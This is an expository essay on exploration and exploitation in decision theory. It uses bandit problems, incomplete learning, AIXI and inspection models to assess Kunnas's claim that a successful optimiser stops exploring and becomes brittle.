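Mathematicians study the weaker kind of decay in bandit problems, where a player faces several slot machines with unknown payoff rates and chooses one to play in each round. In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, a player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever has paid $10 twice and the right one once. The left lever looks better, but the right one may have been unlucky, and the player can only find out by pulling it again.

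Regret, the usual measure of a player's performance, is the total payoff she misses by not playing the best machine in every round. If one machine pays one unit in 60 per cent of rounds and the other pays one unit in 50 per cent, each play of the worse machine adds 0.1 to her expected regret. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower bound on how often she has to play the worse one. The bound applies to strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, whatever the payoff rates are. This excludes always playing the same machine, because if that machine is the worse one, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

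For any strategy that meets this condition, the expected number of plays of the worse machine grows at least as fast as

ln(n) / D, where D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here n is the number of rounds, p is the payoff rate of the worse machine and q is that of the better one. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average play of the worse machine gives that its rate is p and not q. For rates of 50 and 60 per cent, D is about 0.0204, which gives about 677 plays of the worse machine in a million rounds and about 1,354 in a trillion. The number of these plays keeps growing, but their share of all rounds falls from about one in 1,500 to one in 740 million.

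The logarithm comes from the loss a player risks by giving up on a machine by mistake. If the apparently worse machine is really the better one, she loses something in every remaining round after abandoning it, so the possible loss grows in proportion to n. To limit the expected loss, she needs the chance of this mistake to fall to roughly 1 in n. The chance that a machine paying 60 per cent would produce a record typical of a 50 per cent machine shrinks exponentially with the number of plays, and after 677 plays it is about 1 in a million. Ten times as many rounds therefore requires only about 113 more plays, just as a tenfold loss required only three or four more tests.

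Lai and Robbins also describe a strategy that reaches the bound. The player keeps track of which machine is leading. For each of the others, she calculates the highest payoff rate that its record still makes plausible, and plays it again if this rate is at least as high as the leader's average. The rule for what counts as plausible loosens as the rounds go by, so a machine she has neglected for long enough will get another try even though its record hasn't changed.

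Another method, Thompson sampling, starts with a prior over the payoff rates. In each round the player draws a set of rates at random from her posterior and plays the machine that would be best if those rates were right. If she thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the second machine is better, she plays it 3 per cent of the time. Lattimore and Szepesvári explain that she explores less as more data narrows the posterior. She may never stop completely, because finite data usually leave some chance that the other machine is better.

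The bound that gives the figure of 677 describes growth in the very long run, so fewer plays may be possible in a million rounds. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) show in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that regret can grow quite differently before then. At first the player can't tell the machines apart and plays them about equally, so regret grows almost in a straight line. Then she begins to notice differences, and regret grows logarithmically only in a final phase. In their simulation of Thompson sampling on six machines that paid out between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time, regret stayed below the theoretical "lower bound" unless the number of rounds was extremely large.

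Whether a player has to explore forever also depends on what she knows at the start. *Bounded Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2013) shows that a player who knows the best machine's payoff rate and its lead over the others can keep her total regret below a fixed limit however long she plays. Suppose she knows that one machine pays 60 per cent and the other 50 per cent, but not which is which. She can discover a mistake just by playing her favourite, because if it keeps paying only 50 per cent, the other machine must be better. Without this knowledge, she learns nothing about the other machine by playing her favourite.

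### The risk of exploring as little as possible

A strategy that meets the Lai–Robbins bound has the lowest average regret in the long run, but it can still go badly wrong. Fan and Glynn (2021) show in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that for such strategies, the chance of regret above a large amount x falls only roughly as fast as 1/x. Regret that large usually occurs because the best machine has a run of bad luck early on and the player hardly ever tries it again.

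The problem gets worse if the player's model is even slightly wrong. One strategy that Fan and Glynn analyse assumes that payoffs vary around their average by a known amount. If the best machine's payoffs vary much more than that, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds, because a bad start is more likely than the strategy allows for. More exploration reduces this danger. Even when the model is correct, doubling exploration lowers the chance of regret above x from roughly 1/x to roughly 1/x² or less.

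A pure optimiser can allow for error in its assumption about how much payoffs vary without valuing exploration for its own sake. It has to give some probability to the assumption being wrong, and it will then need more evidence before it gives up on a machine.

### Which goals lead to which kind of decay

Whether exploration stops or only becomes rare depends partly on how the agent values the future. Suppose an optimiser discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per round. It knows that one machine pays 60 per cent of the time and expects another to pay 50 per cent of the time, but is unsure about the second. Trying the second machine once lowers its expected reward by 0.1. At best, the second machine pays every time, and an extra 0.4 in every later round is worth 39.6 today. So once the probability that the second machine is better falls below about 1 in 400, the possible gain can't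 justify another try, and the optimiser stops exploring for good, even though the second machine may be better.

A more patient optimiser stops later. With a discount factor of 0.9999, another try could be worthwhile until the probability falls below about 1 in 40,000. But any fixed factor below 1 limits what a discovery could be worth, so if rewards are bounded and each trial gives up a fixed amount of reward, exploring always stops being worthwhile at some level of confidence.

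By contrast, an agent that tries to keep long-run regret low without discounting keeps exploring, at a rate that falls towards zero, because the amount it could lose by giving up on the wrong machine grows without limit with the number of rounds it expects to play. If it followed the Lai–Robbins rate in the example exactly, it would play the worse machine about once in 20,000 rounds around the millionth round, and about once in 20 billion around the trillionth. If someone repaired that machine, the agent might not find out for a very long time.

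An agent that cares only about its average reward per round can achieve its goal with many different amounts of exploration. Lai and Robbins mention an early strategy of Robbins's in which the player tries each of two machines at fixed, increasingly rare times, and otherwise plays the one with the better record. She might try the first machine in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the second in rounds 2, 20, 200 and so on. She never stops trying both, so she eventually learns which is better, and the forced trials become too rare to affect her average. She could explore many times more often and still reach the same average, as long as the share of rounds she spent exploring went to zero.

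This complicates Kunnas's claim that the trap would catch even an agent with an infinite time horizon. The Lai–Robbins player always has another exploratory trial ahead of her, but the share of her rounds she spends exploring approaches zero.

She isn't quite a pure optimiser either, because she has to do well for every possible pair of payoff rates, whereas a pure optimiser averages over them using its own probabilities. But if rewards continue for ever without discounting, the expected total can be infinite for both good and bad strategies, so a pure optimiser would need another rule to choose between them. One possible rule is to minimise long-run regret. With that rule, Kunnas's optimiser would keep trying the methods on its list for ever, but never one that wasn't on it.

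## How a rational learner can stop with a false belief

An optimiser that discounts future rewards can permanently abandon the better option even if it has considered the right possibilities, updates its probabilities correctly and follows the best policy available. Economists call this incomplete learning, and it supports Kunnas's conclusion better than his own paperclip example does.

### A shop with two prices

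Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shopkeeper who can charge one of two prices but doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. The shopkeeper learns about a price only by charging it. Rothschild found that a shopkeeper following the best policy can still settle permanently on the less profitable price.

In a simpler version, demand is unknown at only one price. Suppose the old price earns a sure 0.5 per customer. The new price earns 1 if the customer buys and 0 if not. Either 70 per cent of customers will buy at the new price or 30 per cent will, and the owner thinks the two are equally likely. She discounts future earnings by a factor of 0.9 per customer.

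Each sale at the new price multiplies the odds that the price is good by 7/3, and each refusal multiplies them by 3/7. A sale and a refusal cancel out, so her belief depends only on how many more refusals than sales she has seen. She gives the new price a 30 per cent chance of being good if refusals are one ahead, and about 15.5 per cent if they are two ahead.

To decide whether to continue, she can consider keeping the new price until refusals gain one more on sales, then going back to the old price for good. Let x be the value today of 1 unit received at the moment she goes back. If the next customer refuses, that moment comes one customer from now. If he buys, refusals have to gain two instead of one, which replaces x with x². When s is the chance of a sale,

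x = 0.9 × [(1 − s) + s × x²].

The solution for x below 1 is about 0.345 if the new price is good and 0.805 if it is bad. A good new price earns 0.2 more per customer than the old price, and a bad one earns 0.2 less. Until she goes back, that difference is worth a total of 0.2 × (1 − x) / (1 − 0.9), a gain of 1.31 if the price is good and a loss of 0.39 if it is bad. Continuing is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the new price has more than about a 23 per cent chance of being good. She continues when refusals are one ahead and stops when they are two ahead. Planning to hold out for longer wouldn't help, because each further refusal would make the new price less likely to be good.

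If r is the chance that refusals ever gain one on sales when the price is good, the same reasoning without discounting gives r = 0.3 + 0.7r². The solutions are 3/7 and 1, and 3/7 is the right one because a good price sells more often than not, so refusals may never get ahead. Refusals must gain one twice to get two ahead, so the owner abandons a good price with probability (3/7)², or about 18 per cent.

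With a discount factor of 0.99, the possible gain is 11.6 and the possible loss is 0.48, so she continues while the chance that the price is good exceeds about 4 per cent. That chance is 7.3 per cent when refusals outnumber acceptances by three and 3.3 per cent when they outnumber them by four. She therefore stops when the difference reaches four. If the price is good, she abandons it with probability (3/7)⁴, or about 3.4 per cent.

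| Refusals ahead when she stops | Expected total, factor 0.9 | Expected total, factor 0.99 | Chance of abandoning a good price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.46 | 55.6 | 43% |
| 2 | 5.53 | 57.8 | 18% |
| 3 | 5.48 | 58.6 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 5.41 | 58.8 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 5.33 | 58.7 | 1.4% |

The less patient owner could reduce her chance of abandoning a good price from 18 to 3.4 per cent by waiting until refusals were four ahead, but her expected total would fall from 5.53 to 5.41. If she never stopped, her expected total would be 5, the same as if she had never tried the new price.

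Her confidence is also justified when she stops. Of 1,000 such shops with a factor of 0.9, about 500 have a good new price, and about 92 of those abandon it. The other 500 have a bad one, and all of them eventually abandon it. So about 92 of the 592 owners who stop are wrong, or 15.5 per cent, which is the same probability each of them assigns to being wrong. The 92 were unlucky, and they can't learn that from what they see at the old price.

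### How much patience helps

A discount factor can represent the chance that the agent will still be around to collect the next reward. A shop with a 10 per cent chance of closing after each customer has a factor of 0.9, and can expect about nine more customers after the present one. With a factor of 0.99, it can expect about 99 more. The 18 per cent figure is therefore less alarming than it looks, because it applies to an owner who expects to close soon.

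The chance of abandoning a good price falls to about 0.3 per cent with a discount factor of 0.999 and 0.02 per cent with a factor of 0.9999. In this example, it is always below 4.4 times the gap between the discount factor and 1. The loss from abandoning a good price is inversely proportional to that gap, so the expected loss stays below 0.9 however patient she is. An optimiser planning for billions of years could make the same kind of error, but would do so very rarely.

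*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of the field, lists the claim that optimal policies lead to incomplete learning among its "myths", because it holds only with discounting. The optimal policy with discounting uses the Gittins index, the sure payment per round that an agent would value as much as the chance to try an uncertain option. For the owner with a discount factor of 0.9, the new price has an index of about 0.61 before she tries it, 0.54 when refusals are one ahead and 0.45 when they are two ahead. She stops trying it when the index drops below the 0.5 she can get from the old price. According to the survey, F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the version of this rule without discounting leads to complete learning.

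With discounting, incomplete learning can also occur in problems other than Rothschild's shop. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof for a choice among many options. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, considered a wider class of problems and showed that under general conditions a discounting agent's beliefs eventually settle, though not always on the truth. The best policy leads to complete learning in some of these problems but not in others. For example, if sales at the old price also revealed something about demand at the new one, the shop's owner could keep learning about the new price without charging it.

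Complete learning may also require only a small loss. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) showed that an agent can always learn whatever its observations could in principle reveal by following a policy as close to optimal as it likes. Suppose the owner with a discount factor of 0.9 goes back to the old price but plans to try the new one on every hundredth customer. She would eventually learn the truth, and the plan lowers her expected total by less than 0.00001 because she discounts the trials so heavily. But when the hundredth customer arrives, trying the new price will lower her expected total by about 0.1, so a pure optimiser would skip the trial.

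### Which false beliefs last

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, considers someone returning to camp who sees the grass moving and suspects a snake. She can cross the grass and risk a painful but not fatal bite, or take a long detour. She finds out whether there was a snake only if she crosses. If a bite is as bad as 20 detours and crossing without being bitten does her no harm, she should cross when she knows the chance of a snake is below 1 in 20.

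If she has to learn the chance of a snake from experience and discounts the future, her best policy may start with crossing, but once she takes the detour she never crosses again. She switches only after meeting a snake, and if snakes are rare, she then overestimates the chance of meeting another. A bite on an early crossing could persuade her that snakes are common when only one crossing in a hundred is dangerous. Had she been too optimistic, she would have kept crossing and got more evidence, but she gets no evidence to correct her pessimism because she has stopped crossing.

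Incomplete learning gives Kunnas only limited support. It explains why an optimiser might keep avoiding something harmless, or miss a better method, but an optimiser still sees the results of the method it uses. The shop owner, for example, goes back to a price whose earnings are certain, so she misses an opportunity but is in no danger. For an optimiser's usual method to harm it unexpectedly, the hazard would have to give no warning during normal use, and the optimiser would need a reason not to run the test that would reveal it. Both conditions are possible in the theory of AIXI.

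### AIXI

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives each one a prior probability, usually higher for shorter programs. After each observation it updates these probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Nobody could build it, because no computer can do the calculation exactly. But it is close to a perfect version of a pure optimiser, and if the world is computable, the true environment is among those it considers from the start.

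Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the average gap between its expected reward and the best available from its position would shrink to zero. It could still make infinitely many mistakes, as long as they became rare enough. Orseau (2010) disproved the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and showed that choosing a different fixed prior doesn't solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) write in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the key idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising because people normally assume that such an agent balances exploring and exploiting in a principled way.

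Lattimore and Hutter use two environments to show why it is so hard to explore enough. In both, the agent has two buttons, "up" and "down". At first, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. In one environment, pressing "down" enough times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press. The agent can't tell the two environments apart by pressing "down" only occasionally.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the hidden reward unlocks after 29 presses. If the agent tries all 29 and nothing happens, it has given up about a quarter of the discounted value of its future. The attempt is worthwhile only if the agent thinks there is more than about a 34 per cent chance that the reward exists. If it starts at 20 per cent, it will press "up" for ever and, if the reward does exist, get half of what it could have had. Its estimate will stay at 20 per cent even after a billion presses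 of "up", because "up" gives the same results whether or not the reward exists. Even if it tried 29 presses and failed, it couldn't rule out a reward that takes 30.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a simplified example of the same kind of agent, one that considers far fewer environments than AIXI. The agent has to explore early in its life. But if it explores at step 100 or later, the chance of benefiting from exploring again is then too small to justify the reward it would give up.

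AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own course of action nevertheless converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may not. So Kunnas is right that an optimiser can stop exploring as its measured accuracy approaches 100 per cent, and AIXI may still be wrong about a much better action when that happens.

### A prior that predicts disaster

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can fail to run even one test. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but sends it to "hell", where the reward is zero forever, if it ever deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment most of the weight, while still giving every other computable environment some probability.

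If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior gives the hell environment about 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI expects at most about 0.01 from deviating from its current policy. It will stick to that policy if it expects more than 0.01 from it. As long as it does, the hell environment and the ordinary alternatives predict the same observations, so the hell environment keeps its 99 per cent weight. If AIXI has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, this prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

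The shop owner abandons a good price because of bad luck, and greater patience makes that less likely. Patience doesn't protect AIXI from the dogmatic prior, because AIXI never collects the evidence that could correct its belief. A very short-sighted AIXI can do better. If it cares only about the next digit and expects the policy's prediction to be wrong, it has nothing to lose by choosing the other digit.

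A fear much smaller than a 99 per cent prior probability of hell can stop an agent from exploring if it is already doing well. An optimiser that earns 0.9 out of a possible 1 will refuse any deviation that it thinks has more than a 10 per cent chance of permanent disaster, because even a perfect result otherwise wouldn't compensate. Suppose it also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a hidden defect will soon destroy it. It could find and repair the defect by opening the machinery, but it thinks that doing so has at least a 10 per cent chance of permanent disaster. Leaving the machinery closed is worth about 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89, and opening it is worth at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The optimiser will therefore leave it closed, even if opening it is actually harmless and the defect is real. This is very close to the collapse Kunnas describes, except that the optimiser's model included the possibility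 of the defect all along.

It is also hard to say which priors are reasonable. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language it uses to measure how short a program is. For an agent that only predicts, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors when the sequence follows a computable rule. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such bound. In their construction, a language that makes ordinary programs at most seven bits longer is enough to bring the expected value of any deviation below 0.01. They consider such languages unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

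Adding an exploration rule can prevent this kind of lock-in, but the agent would then sometimes act against its own calculation of expected value. For example, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies a different idealised agent, which takes a random action in a small fixed share of rounds. The paper proves that this agent can get as close as its designer likes to the best reward available from its position, if its set of hypotheses includes the truth about its own future rewards.

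"The best reward available from its position" is a weak standard, though. If the agent is in a trap where no action gives any reward, every action counts as optimal. An agent that has to meet the standard in every environment must also test possible traps, since one of them might contain the best reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that in environments where some mistakes are permanent, "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." So AIXI's failure to meet the standard doesn't prove that it should have explored more, because if opening the machinery really would have destroyed the optimiser, its refusal would have saved it.

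Leike and Hutter mention an important exception, in which an agent that maximises expected reward does learn to act optimally without an added exploration rule and without valuing exploration for its own sake. The agent considers only environments with a fixed set of states in which it can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. How far ahead it looks also grows without limit as it gets older.

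## When exploration stays worth its cost for ever

In Rothschild's shop, demand at each price never changes, so the owner needs to learn it only once. If customers' tastes changed, what she knew about demand at the new price would slowly go out of date, and she might have good reason to try it again. A pure optimiser would also have a lasting reason to explore if there were always something else worth learning. It would not have to value exploration for its own sake in either case.

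### The inspection rule

Suppose an optimiser relies on an underground pipe. In each period, the pipe springs a leak with probability h, and the leak wastes L per period until the optimiser repairs it. The optimiser can find a leak only by digging down to the pipe, which costs c.

If the optimiser digs every T periods, it spends c/T per period on digging. The chance that a leak starts between two digs is about hT, and on average it starts halfway through and runs for T/2 periods. Leaks therefore waste hT × LT/2 per interval, or hLT/2 per period, and the total cost per period is

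c/T + hLT/2.

A longer interval means less digging but more waste. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2c / (hL)).

With c = 1 and L = 1,000, the results are:

| Chance of a new leak per period (h) | Best interval | Chance that a dig finds a leak | Total cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 14 periods | 1 in 7,000 | 0.14 |
| 0.0000001 | 141 periods | 1 in 71,000 | 0.014 |
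| 0.000000001 | 1,414 periods | 1 in 707,000 | 0.0014 |

The optimiser may know h exactly and still not know whether a leak began yesterday. Straight after a dig, it is certain that the pipe is sound, but its uncertainty then grows every period until another dig is worthwhile. It keeps digging for ever because a new leak can start after any clean inspection. In the earlier example of a production method with a hidden defect, the evidence from a clean test never went out of date, because the defect was either present from the start or absent.

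Discounting doesn't end the inspections either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimiser in the top row digs every 19 periods instead of every 14. A discounting agent can stop exploring permanently when payoffs never change, because the chance of finding something better doesn't rise while it isn't looking. But the chance of a leak grows between inspections and eventually justifies a dig, unless a leak would do less damage than the digging costs.

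If the optimiser has to estimate h from experience, it digs less and less often as long as it finds no leak. Suppose it has gone N periods without a leak and estimates h at 1/N. After a million periods it digs about every 45 periods, and after a trillion about every 45,000. This is the weaker kind of decay, in which exploration becomes rare but never stops. Exploration can stop altogether if the optimiser's prior gave some probability to h being exactly zero. After enough periods without a leak, the optimiser would be almost sure that the pipe can't leak, and if it discounts the future, it would eventually stop digging, as the shop owner does.

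### Payoffs that drift

Mathematicians have studied the same problem using slot machines whose payoff rates change. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) limits these changes with a "variation budget", V. Each round uses up as much of the budget as the largest change in any machine's average payoff, and the total over all n rounds can't exceed V. The changes may be gradual or sudden. Regret is now how much less the player wins on average than someone who always plays whichever machine is best at that moment. According to *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024), a near-optimal strategy has a worst-case regret of about V^(1/3) × n^(2/3), ignoring a constant factor.

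Suppose the changes in payoff rates can total 10 in every million rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The formula then gives a regret of about 0.02 per round, whether the player continues for a million rounds or a trillion. If the payoff rates never changed, her regret per round would shrink towards zero.

Some of this regret arises because payoffs vary by chance, so it takes many plays to learn a machine's rate. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) considers machines that always pay exactly their current rate, so a single play reveals it. The player still has to go back to the other machines, because one of them can become the best without any change in the one she is playing. In Zhang's strategy, the player divides the rounds into blocks, tries each machine once at the start of a block and plays the best of them for the rest of it. The length of a block depends on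 the square root of the ratio of the trials' cost to the rate of change, as the interval between digs does. With two machines and changes of at most 10 in a million rounds, a block lasts about 316 rounds.

Knowing the limit on change can also make it safe to give up on a machine. If each machine's payout can't change by more than 0.1 in total, one that pays 0.3 can never pay more than 0.4, and one that pays 0.6 can never pay less than 0.5, so the player can abandon the worse machine for good. If two machines start less than 0.2 apart, she has to keep checking both unless she knows that nothing will change.

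A player who doesn't know whether the machines will change has to balance the regret from exploring if they don't against the regret from missing a change if they do. Suppose the worse of two machines may at some point become better than the other by 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, Zhang's formula implies that a player who accepts a regret of 10 over a million unchanging rounds could have a regret of about 1,100 if the change happens. If she accepts only 1, she could have about 9,200.

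### Unlimited useful knowledge

An optimiser in an unchanging world may also have a reason to explore for ever. In *Exploration Unbound*, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) imagine a student who earns money by reciting the digits of π. Each day he gives his teacher as many digits as he likes. The teacher pays him if they are all right and fines him if any is wrong, and both the payment and the fine rise with the number of digits. He can recite only the digits he already knows or risk guessing the next one.

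In one setting of the formal version, an agent tries to discover an endless sequence of whole numbers. It gains 2^k for giving the first k numbers correctly and loses 2^(k−1) for a wrong answer of the same length. Each new guess at the next number has a 1 in 4 chance of being right.

An agent that knows ten numbers can collect 1,024 in every round. If it guesses the eleventh instead, it gains 2,048 with probability 1/4 and loses 1,024 with probability 3/4. That is an average loss of 256, which is 1,280 worse than the sure reward. But a correct guess adds 1,024 to the reward in every later round, so guessing raises later rewards by an average of 256 per round. Guessing is therefore better on average if more than five rounds remain afterwards. For an agent that knows 20 numbers, every amount is 1,024 times as large, so the threshold is still five rounds.

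This contradicts Kunnas's premise that exploration becomes less beneficial as the agent learns. The agent knows more and more of the sequence, but it is always equally unsure about the next number, and the value of finding that number grows as fast as what the agent gives up to look for it.

The rewards have to be unbounded for this to go on for ever. If the teacher never paid more than he pays for 20 digits, the student would have no reason to guess the twenty-first. More generally, Arumugam and colleagues explain that if rewards are bounded and discounted, an agent that does best by repeating what it knows today should do the same tomorrow, because it learns nothing from the repetition and faces the same choice again.

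When the rewards are unbounded, an agent that stops exploring is provably never optimal, because it could always get a higher total in the long run by learning one more number before it stopped. Always exploring isn't optimal either, because the agent would never use what it had learned and would lose money on average in every round. It therefore has to keep exploring some of the time and using what it has learned the rest of the time.

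Arumugam and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of rounds, no policy beats one that explores with the same probability in every round. They conjecture that with the numbers above, this probability approaches one half as the game gets longer. The claim can't be right as stated, because in a one-round game the agent should take the sure reward. In a long game of known length, it should explore in every round until six are left and then take the sure reward, much as Feynman's diner stops exploring towards the end of her stay. The conjecture seems wrong too. An agent that explores with probability q earns, on average, 1 − 1.25q times the value of what it knows, and that value grows by a fraction 0.25q per round. The best q therefore approaches 0.8 in a long game. These errors don't help Kunnas, because correcting them means the agent should explore more than the paper says.

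A more serious limitation is that rewards can't keep doubling in a finite universe. Even if each paperclip needed only one atom, a paperclip maximiser that started with one paperclip would use up the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe after 266 doublings. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that there may be no limit to how good a language model's answer could be. If so, it would always be worth trying new answers, but it is hard to know whether human satisfaction has no limit.

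### Agents that never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. The paper starts with a "basis", a set of fixed ways of behaving, and treats any agent as switching between them as it gains experience. The agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one.

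Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves around a grid. At each step there is a 0.001 probability that the walls and rewards change to another of ten layouts, so no fixed behaviour stays best for long. The agent cannot directly tell which layout it is in. They compared two versions of a standard learning algorithm over 250 runs. The version that always gave new rewards the same weight kept learning, and it earned more than the version that gave them less and less weight until it stopped learning.

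However, both versions explored by taking a random action 15 per cent of the time. So the experiment shows the benefit of continuing to learn, but it doesn't test whether an agent should continue to explore. An agent can learn a great deal from the ordinary results of its actions without giving anything up to explore.

An agent can also explore for ever without counting as a continual learner. The optimiser with the pipe never settles if the basis contains only "always dig" and "never dig", but it has already settled if the basis also contains "dig every 14 periods". Abel and colleagues prove that almost every continual problem stops being one if you choose a different basis. They argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because a designer can only build certain kinds of program.

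Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a problem with one fixed best policy isn't suitable for studying continual learning, because finding that policy would end the learning. They propose judging an agent by how much better it could have done with another policy in the situations it met. To estimate this, the agent needs enough randomness in its behaviour to have some chance of taking the actions the other policy would have taken.

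*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain kind of agent does worse if it stops learning, however large it is. The agent is part of the world it is learning about, so it can never represent all of it. In the paper's experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, so it controlled everything it experienced, but it still had to keep adapting.

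This depends on the agent's goal, so it isn't a general answer to the idea that control removes the need to explore. The agent maximises "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In the version used for learning agents, an agent scores zero by definition once its predictions stop changing. The agent is therefore more like the restaurant visitor who enjoys novelty than like a paperclip maximiser.

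*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists ten desirable properties of a continual learner and says that no known published evaluation shows a single agent with all of them.

### Whether control removes the need to explore

In *The Brittle Superintelligence*, Kunnas argues that a successful optimiser gains control of its surroundings, which makes them more predictable and leaves it with less to gain from exploring or keeping spare methods. In terms of the inspection rule, he expects h to fall.

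Control can lower h, since the optimiser could install a better pipe, but removing every source of change would be much harder. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four reasons why an AI system's world changes after deployment: its own actions affect the world, conditions change for reasons outside its control, people revise its goals, and it meets situations that never came up in training. A pure optimiser has a fixed goal, but the other three could still affect it. Its hardware would age even if no outsider could interfere with it.

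Their example of an agent changing its own world is a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft began using in 2021, which learns from its matches between drivers and riders as it makes them. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes which matches are possible next. Behdin and colleagues report that the system brings in more than $30 million of extra annual revenue. This is evidence that continual learning can pay for itself, though it doesn't show how much the system explores. Their example of a system with no need to learn is a checkers program that has provably solved the game. An optimiser would need to understand and control the whole world as completely as that program understands checkers before it could safely stop exploring.

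Control also often depends on continued checking. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees only because it keeps measuring the temperature. If someone removed the sensor because the temperature had been steady, the room would soon drift from 20 degrees.

Success may also raise L. Kunnas expects the optimiser to move all its production to one method, so a fault in that method would cause a much larger loss. If h falls a hundredfold while L grows a hundredfold, the best interval between inspections is still 14 periods. If L grows faster than h falls, the optimiser should inspect more often.

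His argument about spare methods is stronger. The optimiser can respond to a lower h by digging less often, but a second pipe costs the same to maintain in every period. When h is 0.0000001, leaks and digs cost only 0.014 per period in total, so a spare pipe that costs 0.02 per period isn't worth keeping even if it would save all of that. As h approaches zero, the optimiser still inspects occasionally, but it eventually drops a backup with a fixed running cost.

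The optimiser may also stop inspecting if h falls quickly enough. Suppose control halves h every 10,000 periods and the optimiser has a discount factor of 0.99. Even a leak that ran for ever would cause a discounted loss of only 100,000. Once the optimiser has found the pipe sound and thinks the chance of any future leak is below 1 in 100,000, it has no reason to dig again. But if its estimate is right, it is also in very little danger.

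The optimiser is in more danger if it overestimates its control. If it believes that h is 0.0000001 when it is really 0.00001, it digs every 141 periods instead of every 14, and its total cost rises from 0.14 to 0.71 per period, which is wasteful but not disastrous. If it believes that h is exactly zero, it never digs, and the pipe eventually starts wasting 1,000 per period for good. So Kunnas's reply about control leads to disaster only if the optimiser becomes far too confident that nothing can change.

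### Whether these cases refute Kunnas

Kunnas's main condition for refutation has two versions. The optimiser with the pipe meets the one about accuracy approaching perfection, at least for a hazard it knows about. Even when its model of how often the pipe leaks is perfectly accurate, it never stops spending about 0.07 per period on digging, purely to reduce waste.

It doesn't address the version of the argument in which uncertainty, u, goes to zero, because its uncertainty about the pipe grows again after every dig. Kunnas could fairly reply that his argument is about the case where u does go to zero. But he also claims that success drives u to zero, and in a changing world, even an optimiser with a perfect model of how things change wouldn't know what has changed since it last looked. He also writes in his essay that the optimiser faces "irreducible environmental uncertainty", which is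 hard to reconcile with u going to zero.

None of these cases meets his separate condition about unknown unknowns. The optimiser knows that pipes can leak, the bandit player knows that payoffs can change, and the student knows that π has another digit. Looking for a known hazard can reveal an unknown one by accident. For example, an optimiser digging for leaks might discover that the ground under its factory is collapsing. But unless it can estimate how often it will meet kinds of surprise it has never listed, it will dig only as often as the risk of leaks makes worthwhile.

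## Whether unknown unknowns can be given a probability

An optimiser that digs for leaks knows what it is looking for. To budget for hazards it has never thought of, it would need to estimate how often they occur and how much harm they cause, and Kunnas thinks it can't.

### Kunnas's pricing dilemma

*The Brittle Superintelligence* divides exploration into two kinds. The agent can calculate the value of exploring within its current framework, such as by testing a variation on a known method, but Kunnas says this can't reveal anything the framework leaves out. Exploring outside the framework could, but the agent can't estimate what that is worth. He asks how a physicist who knows only Newton's laws could calculate the expected value of discovering quantum mechanics. As the model improves, exploration within the framework loses its value, and the agent puts its resources into the certain gains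 from exploitation rather than into exploration whose value it can't calculate.

A commenter on the online post *The “map” and “territory” analogy as it pertains to potentially novel territories* raises the same problem using a repeated game. The players have settled into a pattern that satisfies both, although they have never tried many of the possible moves. Trying a new one means taking a loss now, and it is hard for a player to value the information she would gain when she has no idea what she will find.

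The two kinds of exploration overlap more than Kunnas allows. In the 1890s, physicists measured the radiation from heated cavities to test existing theories, and the results led Max Planck to the first quantum hypothesis in 1900. In Kuhn's own account, scientists working within a framework find the anomalies that eventually overturn it.

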